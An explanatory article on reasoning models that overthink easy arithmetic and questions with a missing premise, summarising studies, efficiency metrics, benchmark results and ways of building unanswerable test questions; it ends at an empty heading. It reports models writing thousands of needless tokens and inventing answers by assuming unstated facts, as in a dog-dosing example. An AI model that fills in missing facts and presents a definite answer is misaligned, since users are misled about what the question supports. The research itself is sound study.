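# Overthinking on trivial, unanswerable and missing-premise questions by reasoning models

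## What overthinking on easy and unanswerable questions is

In language model research, overthinking means writing far more reasoning than a question needs, with little or no improvement in the answer. The term applies to reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought, or trace, before the final answer. Researchers first described overthinking on simple arithmetic, and soon found that it was worse on questions that can't be answered because a necessary fact is missing.

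The standard example of an easy question comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model reached 5 within 39 tokens (the short words or parts of words that models read and write). It then solved the sum twelve more times, using methods such as subtraction, algebra, binary and Roman numerals, and stopped at 901 tokens.

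*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unanswerable question, "What is the value of a?", with no other information. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2. The paper compares the model to Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that computes for ages and then answers 42.

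### Tokens, traces and training

Providers charge for language models by the token, including the tokens in the chain of thought. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens from customers but bills them as output, and tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, at $50 per million output tokens and the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20. At the Astra price, a response as long as QwQ's 901 tokens costs about 4.5 cents, and one of 39 tokens costs about 0.2 cents. A million responses of each length would cost roughly $45,000 and $2,000.

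Customers have some control over this. OpenAI offers effort settings that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", and says that its models automatically use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. However, GPT-6 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

Nearly every model in this literature starts as a base model, trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To make a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, developers tune the base model on examples of instructions carried out well and then, usually, on human judgements of which response is better. These models answer a school arithmetic question directly or after a few written steps.

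Reasoning models get additional training, mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code if the task was to write code, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This method assumes that each problem has a right answer. GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, scores each attempt against the others at the same question. For an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers rewarded only correct answers and an agreed format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to include the model). That version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company therefore trained the released model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational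 reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. The company then tuned it on selected responses mixed with ordinary non-reasoning data, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Distillation is the cheaper way to make a reasoning model. A developer trains an ordinary model on responses written by a reasoning model, and the ordinary model learns to write long chains of thought too. DeepSeek made several such models, including a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B. They are useful to researchers because the original and distilled models share an architecture and most of their training, so a difference in behaviour points to the reasoning training as the cause.

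### When a premise is missing

Fan and colleagues give the missing fact an exact definition. Let P be the set of premises that a question states, and Q the question itself. Then

F(P, Q) = the set of answers that resolve Q and that follow logically from P.

Take one premise out of P and call the remainder P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise question if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

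where the bars stand for the number of answers in the set. The full question has exactly one answer, and the shortened one does not.

In one of the source questions, taken from a set of school word problems, James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. The task is to find how many metres he runs in a week, and the answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. If the sprint length is deleted, this becomes a missing-premise question, because the total is 9d metres for a sprint of unknown length d. A question that has only lost a detail irrelevant to the answer, such as the runner's name, is not a missing-premise question, since the answer is still 540.

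The shortened question, with nine sprints of unknown length, has no answer if an answer must follow from the stated facts, and infinitely many if an answer need only be compatible with them. Both counts satisfy the definition, which requires only that the number of answers not be one. *RealFin* (2026), a test built from finance questions with a needed condition removed, uses the second reading to explain how a model goes wrong. In the sprint question, 60-metre sprints give a total of 540 metres and 100-metre sprints give 900. Both totals fit the stated facts but neither follows from them, so a model that gives a total has filled in the missing length with a default assumption.

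Fan and colleagues' definition also requires a complete question from which something was removed. "What is the value of a?" doesn't meet this requirement unless the reader imagines a lost line such as a = 2. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement and calls any question under-specified if its context does not determine a unique valid answer. This definition covers more of the questions people type. The advantage of Fan and colleagues' definition is that every defective question can be paired with its complete version, and the same model can be tested on both.

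What a good response looks like is partly a matter of taste. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, distinguish five possibilities. With James's sprints, a model can

- state 540 metres as if the length had been given;
- state 540 metres and admit to assuming 60-metre sprints;
- say that the question does not settle the matter;
- give the formula 9d;
- ask how long a sprint is.

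Tong and colleagues rank these from worst to best in that order. Other researchers mostly distinguish only between giving a definite answer and abstaining, or declining to give one, for instance by naming the missing fact or asking for it. GPT-4o combined several of these responses when Fan and colleagues told it that Kyle had bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asked for the original price. It explained how the price depends on the discount, said that it could not calculate the original price without knowing the discount, and offered to finish the calculation if the user supplied it. Given the same question, DeepSeek-R1 produced a long trace and based its answer on an assumption it had made.

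Missing premises are one of several reasons a question can be unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets on which models should sometimes abstain, sorts unanswerable questions into six overlapping groups. James's sprints without a length are a case of underspecified context. The intent can also be unclear, as when someone asks for "the best one" without saying of what. A question can rest on a false premise, like a request for the year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize (he won one). It can also ask for something that nobody knows, something that depends on personal opinion, or something that has changed since the model's training ended. Further detail, such as the length of a sprint, can make a question with a missing premise answerable, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the answer.

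*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes one explanation for all of these. It argues that a model that answers without sufficient knowledge has answered a different question from the one the user asked. The model has replaced a false premise with a true one, or treated a request for an opinion as a request for the majority's opinion. The sprint example fits this explanation, since "540" is the correct answer to a question about 60-metre sprints that the user did not ask.

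### Long thought that pays and long thought that does not

Reasoning models produce long traces because these help on hard problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 96.4% correctly, using an average of 2,704 tokens per response. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered 75.4% correctly, using an average of 553. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, and a non-reasoning model specialised in mathematics got 86.8%, so the chain of thought accounts for only part of the gap.

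Longer reasoning does not always help, even on hard problems. *OckBench* (2025) found that token use generally rose with problem difficulty across nine OpenAI reasoning settings. But on problems that the models almost never solved, token use was erratic and often very high, so users often paid for long traces that ended in wrong answers.

On easy questions with a definite answer, the extra tokens add almost no accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran both models on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.1% using 845 tokens, and Llama scored 95.6% using 166. The reasoning model used about five times as many tokens as Llama in both tests, but its accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the competition problems and 1.5 points higher on the school ones.

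The benefit of thinking also depends on model size. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and counts a query as simple if a bright middle-school student could solve it. On simple reasoning tasks, models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters gained the most from thinking, and larger models gained less.

Reasoning models also do some excess reasoning on harder questions. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had already committed to its final answer. These shares were measured in hindsight, and some of the later checking might have caught an error in another run, so they are better read as an upper bound on what a model could safely skip. In October 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination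 Methods for Overthinking* still reported substantial overthinking in all six models it covers, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming.

A missing premise makes reasoning models write even more, and Fan and colleagues separate this effect from ordinary overthinking by subtraction. On intact questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o wrote 212 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,226. The difference of about a thousand tokens is ordinary overthinking. With one needed number removed, GPT-4o wrote 202 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246. The missing premise accounts for DeepSeek-R1's increase of two thousand tokens. This increase is a more trustworthy measure than the thousand-token difference because it compares one model with itself on nearly the same words, whereas GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differ in many ways, including how they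 split text into tokens.

People do not seem to need extra effort to establish that a fact is missing, though it is conceivable that models need those two thousand tokens to do so. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) timed volunteers on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The 83 participants whose data they kept took about as long on both kinds and were, if anything, slightly quicker on mathematics questions that had no answer. That makes sense if solving a problem is a search that ends when the person finds that information is missing. The study was small and exploratory, with 24 questions, and the participants had seen examples of unanswerable questions beforehand.

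Unlike humans, the reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, from six families, wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more (an 85% probability under the statistical model). The non-reasoning versions of the same models showed no clear difference. The effect is much weaker than the one Fan and colleagues found, possibly because the prompt in the later experiment warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they saw that it was.

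### Cost, delay and invented answers

Waste on this scale matters even when the answer is right, because every reasoning token takes processor time and energy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) observes that users now routinely wait tens of seconds before the first word of an answer appears. A low price per token does not prevent this waste. In *OckBench*, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that looks cheap to run, averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B used 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right.

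A wrong answer to an unanswerable question can do more harm than a slow one. Kirichenko and colleagues open with a dog owner who writes that the vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of Prednisone, a steroid, and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so answering with a single dose means guessing the weight. The question has the same structure as the sprint problem, but a wrong answer here could harm the dog.

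Gu and colleagues point out that people who ask a model medical questions often leave out symptoms, test results or the drugs they already take, and still want a concrete recommendation. The models Gu and colleagues tested did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the under-specified ones. A user who can see the reasoning trace might find some sign of doubt in it, but some providers, such as OpenAI, hide the trace and show only the answer.

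## Measuring wasted tokens on trivial questions

To measure wasted tokens, researchers need a standard for how many tokens a question requires, and they can't get one from the question alone. In the first systematic study of overthinking, published in December 2024, Chen and colleagues counted everything after the first correct answer in a response as excess. Two studies from 2025 used other standards. A benchmark of basic arithmetic compared 53 models with each other, and a study of simple queries compared the same model with its thinking switched on and off.

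### Splitting a response into solutions

Chen and colleagues asked models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" and found that the reasoning models they tested used about twenty times as many tokens as the non-reasoning ones (1,953% more). QwQ-32B-Preview used 901 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 used 936. DeepSeek-R1 counted apples, then fingers, then steps along a number line, and later checked that two oranges and three bananas make five fruits.

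To find out which tokens were unnecessary, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B divide each response into solutions, where a solution is any part of the response that states an answer. QwQ's response contains thirteen solutions, and all of them give 5. Their first metric, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response that the model had written when it first reached the correct answer. For a test of N questions,

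ξ_O = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × (T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 if none is. QwQ reached 5 after 39 tokens, so its outcome efficiency on this question is 39/901 = 4.3%.

Solving a sum in several ways might have some value of its own, since a new approach can deepen a reader's understanding. Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their second metric, process efficiency, gives credit for variety. GPT-4o sorted the solutions in each response into groups that use the same strategy, and only the first solution in each group counts as efficient. If Dᵢ is the number of tokens in those solutions, then

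ξ_P = (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ / Tᵢ).

GPT-4o found seven strategies in QwQ's thirteen solutions.

| Strategy | Solutions | Tokens in the first of them |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that 2 plus 3 is 5 | 1, 6, 11 | 39 |
| Breaking the addition into smaller steps | 2, 5 | 109 |
| Counting objects | 3, 4 | 39 |
| Checking by subtraction | 7 | 29 |
| Solving a simple equation | 8 | 29 |
| Converting to binary or Roman numerals | 9, 10 | 19 |
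| Considering modular arithmetic or programming | 12, 13 | 59 |

The process efficiency is therefore (39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59)/901 = 323/901 = 35.8%.

This measure undercounts wasted tokens. It counts the 59 tokens on settings where 2 plus 3 might not be 5 as efficient, although they don't help someone who wanted the sum. The formula also ignores whether a solution is correct, so a model could raise its score by adding irrelevant but novel material.

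### Results on school and competition problems

Chen and colleagues applied both metrics to ASDIV (2,305 problems), GSM8K (1,319) and MATH500, three tests of increasing difficulty. They compared QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model specialised in mathematics.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
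|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| ASDIV | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 1.0 | 213 | 96.3% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 92.6% | 1.0 | 220 | 92.6% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8% | 1.0 | 317 | 95.8% | 100% |
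| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.3 70B | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8% | 1.0 | 593 | 86.8% | 100% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

On ASDIV, QwQ was only 1.3 points more accurate than Llama, and most of QwQ's extra tokens came after its first correct answer. Among responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

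QwQ's first solution on ASDIV took 287 tokens on average, or 38.7% of its response. Llama's entire response was shorter than QwQ's first solution. Outcome efficiency counts all 287 tokens as useful, so it understates the excess on easy questions. Differences in how the two models split text into tokens probably account for only a small part of the gap between them.

Later solutions also tended to repeat earlier ones. The second solution was less likely to use a new strategy than the third, because the models often checked their first answer by the same method before trying another. From the fourth solution onwards, the share using a new strategy was 11.5% lower than for the third.

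On MATH500, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, both models wrote more solutions for the easier problems, but the number of tokens rose steadily with difficulty. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 at levels 4 and 5, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Token use still rose because solutions to hard problems are much longer. Dividing the averages in the table gives roughly 210 tokens per solution for QwQ on ASDIV and 750 on MATH500, the harder test. QwQ wrote 9% fewer solutions per problem on MATH500, but each was about three and a half times as long, so total tokens per problem more than tripled.

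The models write more on harder problems, as they should, but they repeat themselves most on the problems that need it least. At level 1, the easiest in MATH500, both models had an outcome efficiency below 50%.

Outcome efficiency is harder to interpret when models differ in accuracy, because a wrong response scores zero. A model that writes a single solution always has T̂ = T, so its outcome efficiency equals its accuracy. On MATH500, Llama's outcome efficiency is 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1's is 51.0%, even though Llama solved 21 percentage points fewer problems. Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy roughly corrects for this. By that estimate, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote 44% to 47% of a typical successful response after the first correct answer on MATH500, and 53% to 57% on ASDIV. The MATH500 estimate is within the 41% to 52% that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found for reasoning after the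 model had settled on its final answer.

### Fifty-three models on basic arithmetic

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 tasks, including adding, multiplying, sorting, counting even numbers, and finding the mean or median of a list. A program generates new problems for each evaluation, so models cannot have memorised them. The numbers range from −1,000 to 1,000, and most lists contain 8 to 64 numbers. Each open model received 42,000 problems. Models available only through a provider received far fewer because of the cost.

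By their definition, a model overthinks a task if some other model is at least as accurate and writes less. To rank models, they first convert the average token count T into a token efficiency between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages observed across models and tasks:

E = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min).

They then combine E with the accuracy A in an Overthinking Score:

O = 2AE / (A + E).

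A higher score means less overthinking, despite the metric's name. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and efficiency, so a low value for either one lowers it sharply. A model with 90% accuracy and an efficiency of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while a model with 60% accuracy and an efficiency of 0.6 scores 0.60.

The clearest case is Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which answered 78.9% of the problems correctly with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason, used 6,066 tokens and scored 72.2%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 6,781 tokens and scored 69.5%. For 846 ÷ 18, Phi-4 wrote 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning wrote 1,456 because it did the long division and then checked the result by multiplication, prime factors and a rough estimate.

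Srivastava and colleagues summarise the benchmark by saying that reasoning models write about 18 times as many tokens. That figure is the ratio between Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Phi-4, not an average over reasoning models. The ratio is 11, 14 and 16 for three other pairs.

Reasoning models sometimes do better at arithmetic. Phi-4-mini scored 54.6% and its reasoning version 70.2%. The non-reasoning Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.7% and Qwen3-14B 86.5%, though these are different generations of Qwen and differ in more than reasoning training. Such gains may be partly because not all of these tasks are trivial. Adding 64 three-digit numbers in writing is laborious for a person too, and Qwen2.5 models that scored above 95% on GSM8K scored below 75% here. Extra working can be worth the tokens on a task like that, but not on 2 plus 3.

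Srivastava and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 69.5% to 44.3%. The drop from 72% to 44% in the paper's introduction combines the first model's starting accuracy with the second model's final accuracy. The Qwen3 models lost about 60% of their accuracy, whatever their size. Non-reasoning models, whose responses rarely approach the limit, remained relatively stable.

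The researchers conclude that reasoning models cannot adapt the length of their reasoning to the problem. The token limit is weak evidence for this because it only cuts responses off, and the benchmark's standard prompts do not mention a limit. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 1,013 tokens under it, so nearly every response must have been close to the cut-off. The results can also be read more favourably, since the model kept about three quarters of its accuracy with a sixth of its usual tokens. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the right answer usually appears early.

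For OpenAI's models, Srivastava and colleagues varied the effort setting instead. GPT-5 scored 84% at "minimal" effort, 96% at "low" and 97% at both "medium" and "high". The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, went from 52% at "minimal" to 93% at "low", and gained only three more points at higher settings. Raising effort beyond "low" therefore improved accuracy very little on these tasks. The benchmark lists about 20 tokens per GPT-5 response at "low" and above, compared with 158 at "minimal", so its counts probably exclude hidden reasoning. This makes it unclear how many tokens the higher settings wasted.

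The Overthinking Score can rank a much less accurate model above a more accurate one. Llama 3.2 1B answered 16.3% of the problems correctly and scored 0.278, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 69.5% correctly and scored 0.234. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison, because they determine T_min and T_max. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.348 in the main results and 0.268 in a separate comparison of compressed models, with the same accuracy and token count in both. Srivastava and colleagues report that the ranking changes little when they leave out one model at a time, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the scores.

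### The same model with thinking on and off

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, from October 2025, tests each of eight Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which removes much of the doubt that comes with comparing different models. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind, also included six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured length in words. They first define the excess as the difference in length between the two modes on questions that the model answers correctly without thinking.

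Thinking reportedly took five to twenty times as long on simple queries, with little or no gain. The full results are more varied, as the figures for Qwen3-32B show.

| Test | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, thinking off | Words, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems (ASDIV) | 94.9% | 100.0% | 42 | 290 |
| Dates, counting in years and months | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63 | 1,004 |
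| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 8.8% | 7.3% | 48 | 976 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 74.8% | 70.2% | 21 | 222 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 65.3% | 92.3% | 118 | 764 |
| Dates, counting in days | 17.6% | 82.7% | 377 | 3,993 |

A typical date question in years and months asks what comes 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. Qwen3-32B answered every such question correctly with and without thinking, so the sixteenfold increase in words did not improve accuracy. On the factual questions, which mostly ask for obscure facts, nearly a thousand words of thinking did not help, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The reading questions ask for information from a short passage, but half of them can't be answered from it. Thinking helped some sizes of Qwen3 on these questions and hurt others.

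The paper's introduction lists finding the date 1,000 days after today alongside 7 + 2 as an example of a query on which thinking brings little or no improvement. The last row of the table contradicts this. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B got fewer than one in five questions right when asked for dates such as the one 3,674 days after 26 February 1068. These questions are conceptually simple, but they take many steps and the count has to allow for leap years.

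In Chen and colleagues' test on GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.6% with 220 tokens, about the same accuracy as Qwen3-32B reached in another study with 764 words of thinking and final answer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and settings. It still suggests that ordinary step-by-step working was enough without a long trace, and that much of the apparent benefit of thinking comes from how little Qwen3 writes when thinking is off.

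*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* concludes that thinking is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range, because trivial questions don't need it and very hard ones exceed what the model can do. The evidence for the upper limit comes from Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, whose accuracy with thinking stayed near 50% when the number of days in the date questions doubled and tripled. But the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 89.6% on the original day counts and 85.1% on the tripled ones, so the limit seems peculiar to the larger model. The larger model also thought less, using about 2,500 words on the original day counts compared with about 3,700 for the smaller one.

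The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide the traces into sub-thoughts, each of which must contain a proposed answer, much like a solution in Chen and colleagues' method. They cut each trace after a given number of sub-thoughts, had the model answer from the shortened trace, and plotted the accuracy. This led them to a second definition, in which overthinking begins when one more sub-thought improves accuracy by less than a chosen threshold.

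On the day-counting questions, both models the researchers examined reached that point after eight sub-thoughts. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 63.3% if stopped there, 62.1% after a ninth, and only 52.9% with its full trace. Further thinking lowered its accuracy by about ten points because it kept exploring alternatives after finding the right answer and sometimes abandoned it. Qwen3-32B scored 84.8% after eight sub-thoughts, 85.1% after nine, and 83.8% with its full trace. It usually found the right answer late and then verified it repeatedly, so the extra thinking wasted tokens but barely changed its accuracy. The thresholds differ between the two models, and the researchers chose them after seeing the curves.

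### Hindsight and the value of checking

All of these measurements require knowing the right answer. Outcome efficiency uses it to locate the first correct solution, the on-and-off comparison uses it to identify the questions that required no thinking, and the sub-thought curves use it to compute accuracy. A researcher auditing a model afterward has the answer, but a model working on a new question does not, and nothing in its trace marks its first answer as correct. Some of the text these metrics count as waste is therefore checking that was sensible given the information the model had.

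Chen and colleagues' own results show that checking has some value. If the first solution was correct in just over 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the correct answer came only later in up to 8%. For QwQ on MATH500, that could amount to about 7 of its 93 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers retrained QwQ on responses cut off after the first correct answer, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they left in one further confirming solution, it was 92.8%. The two-point drop is ten problems out of 500, so chance may account for part of it.

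Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the first answer is to be wrong. Suppose a check uses 200 tokens and corrects half of all errors. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, one check in ten corrects an answer, so each correction takes 2,000 tokens on average. If the first answer is right 99% of the time, each correction takes 40,000 tokens. On 2 plus 3, the chance of an error is close to zero, and no number of checks would be worth the tokens. Re-solving can therefore be reasonable on a competition problem and wasteful on a simple sum, and a single efficiency figure does not distinguish the two cases.

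Comparing a model's correct responses to the same question avoids treating every check as waste. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ for each problem in a training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest remaining responses averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. The shortest still contained 2.5 solutions on average, so they included some checking. This standard also relies on hindsight, because the shortest correct response is short partly by luck.

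*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* tests a rule that stops a model once it has verified the same answer a set number of times in a row. The rule is meant to work without an answer key. On the day-counting questions, stopping after two verifications cut Qwen3-235B-A22B's output from 2,722 words to 1,315 and raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 62.2%. The same rule lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 83.8% to 68.9%. Waiting for a third verification brought it back to 80.2%, with 40% fewer words than the full traces. So verification that looks redundant can matter a great deal to one model and not to another. Gemini divided and labelled the traces using a prompt that included the correct answer, so if the rule relied on those labels, it may have done better than it would in real use.

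The newest models named in these three studies are from 2025, including GPT-5, so the figures may not hold for later models. Outsiders can still count the tokens a provider bills for a trivial question and use that count to test OpenAI's statement that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. They cannot calculate outcome or process efficiency if the provider hides the model's trace, because both metrics require the text of every solution.

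Outcome efficiency also doesn't work for questions with a missing premise. No definite answer is correct, so σ is always 0, and a 40-token response that identifies the missing fact gets the same score as a 4,000-token response that makes up a value.

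## Building and scoring a test with missing premises

To test models on missing premises, researchers need a rule for recognising a good response and questions that have no definite answer. They usually make these questions by altering ordinary ones. Some altered questions still have an answer, and scoring rules differ so much between research groups that the same response can pass one test and fail another.

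### Ways to break a question

A formula with an undefined variable is the easiest missing-premise question to produce. Fan and colleagues generated 50 of them with a program that combines numbers, Latin and Greek letters, and operations such as sines and square roots, and always leaves at least one variable without a value. One example is "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The program could produce thousands more, but their flaw is obvious.

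Another 300 questions came from SVAMP, a set of 1,000 elementary-school word problems. The researchers shuffled the set so that the story from one problem came before the question from another. In one example, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones and eats some of each, and the question is "How many pencils does she have?" The researchers picked the 300 by hand because a shuffled question sometimes fits its new story.

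A question that has lost only one fact, such as James's sprint problem without the sprint length, looks much more normal. Fan and colleagues took GSM8K questions with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and threw out the questions that people could still solve, which left 582. They couldn't automate this for the competition problems in MATH500, so they read all 500 and found 58 that they could make unsolvable by removing a premise.

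One of the 58 is about a school of 360 students. It states how many take calculus, how many take each combination of calculus, physics and chemistry, how many take none of them, and that twice as many take chemistry as physics. The question is how many take physics. If c students take calculus and p take physics, the other facts reduce to 3p + c = 510. With c = 180, the answer is 110. If the calculus total were missing, many values of p would fit, but a reader would have to derive the equation to see this.

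*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) records which value is missing from each question. It treats a word problem as variables, equations and known values. "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" becomes y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, and y cannot be determined without x₀. To build the dataset, 21 annotators solved grade-school problems, translated them into equations, and then removed one value that the answer depends on. The researchers discarded a problem if the annotators found it ambiguous or reached a different answer from the official one. Because the dataset records which value is missing, it can test whether a model picks the right clarifying question from a list. For Janet's eggs, "What is the value of x₀?" is right, while "What is the value of x₁?" and "No questions needed" are wrong.

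Kirichenko and colleagues deleted much more for AbstentionBench. They used a text-matching rule to find questions with context before the final question, kept the original, and added a copy without the context. This would reduce James's problem to "How many total meters does he run a week?" They applied the rule to GSM8K, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The method needs almost no labour, but it makes it obvious that information is missing.

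Another option is to have a language model do the damage. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a collection of 40,307 competition problems to rewrite, and called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Their prompt demonstrates five kinds of change:

- **Deleting key information.** Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a race and double the amount for each further kilometre. The original gives the length of the race as 5 kilometres, and the altered version leaves it out.
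- **Making key information vague.** Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- **Adding an unrealistic condition.** A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes.
- **Asking about something absent.** Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has.
- **Deleting the question.** The problem describes the ages of two sisters and ends with "How?"

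*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a dataset whose unsolvable mathematics problems were made by a DeepSeek reasoning model, which planted logical contradictions in solvable ones. The model chose whichever change suited a problem and could decline to alter it. The prompt also told it to try solving its own version and to avoid words such as "unspecified" that would give the flaw away. An abstention rate on this set measures more than the response to missing premises, since no extra fact would repair a problem in which a machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes.

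For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid mathematicians to write new benchmark problems. Reviewers rejected some as ill-posed because the conditions contradicted each other, an assumption was missing, or the answer was not unique. The researchers turned 99 of these rejects into a separate test, so they did not have to add flaws themselves. These flaws are presumably hard to spot, since the problems' writers missed them.

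The table compares the sets by size, whether each question with a missing premise has a complete version (its "twin"), and how easily a reader can see what is missing.

| Method | Source | Broken questions | Complete twin | Visibility of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined letter in a formula | Fan and colleagues | 50 | No | Obvious at a glance |
| Story and question swapped | Fan and colleagues | 300 | No | Obvious on reading |
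| One fact removed, grade school | Fan and colleagues | 582 | Yes | Requires working out what the answer depends on |
| One fact removed, competition | Fan and colleagues | 58 | Yes | May require setting up the equations |
| One variable removed by annotators | Li and colleagues | 23,642 listed, 288 used | Yes | Similar to grade school |
| All context removed by a rule | Kirichenko and colleagues | Up to 3,500 items per dataset, including twins | Yes | Obvious at a glance |
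| Five changes by o3-mini | Song and colleagues | 246 in the test set | Originals exist, but the test does not use them | Varies, up to olympiad level |
| Rejected submissions | Son and colleagues | 99 | No | Hard even for experts |

The hardest sets are small because someone with mathematical training has to check every item. Small sets give coarse results. One question in a set of 58 is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two models is only three questions. The abstention rates that Fan and colleagues report for their 58-question set are all multiples of 1/52, so they probably scored only 52 of the questions.

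### How the questions go wrong

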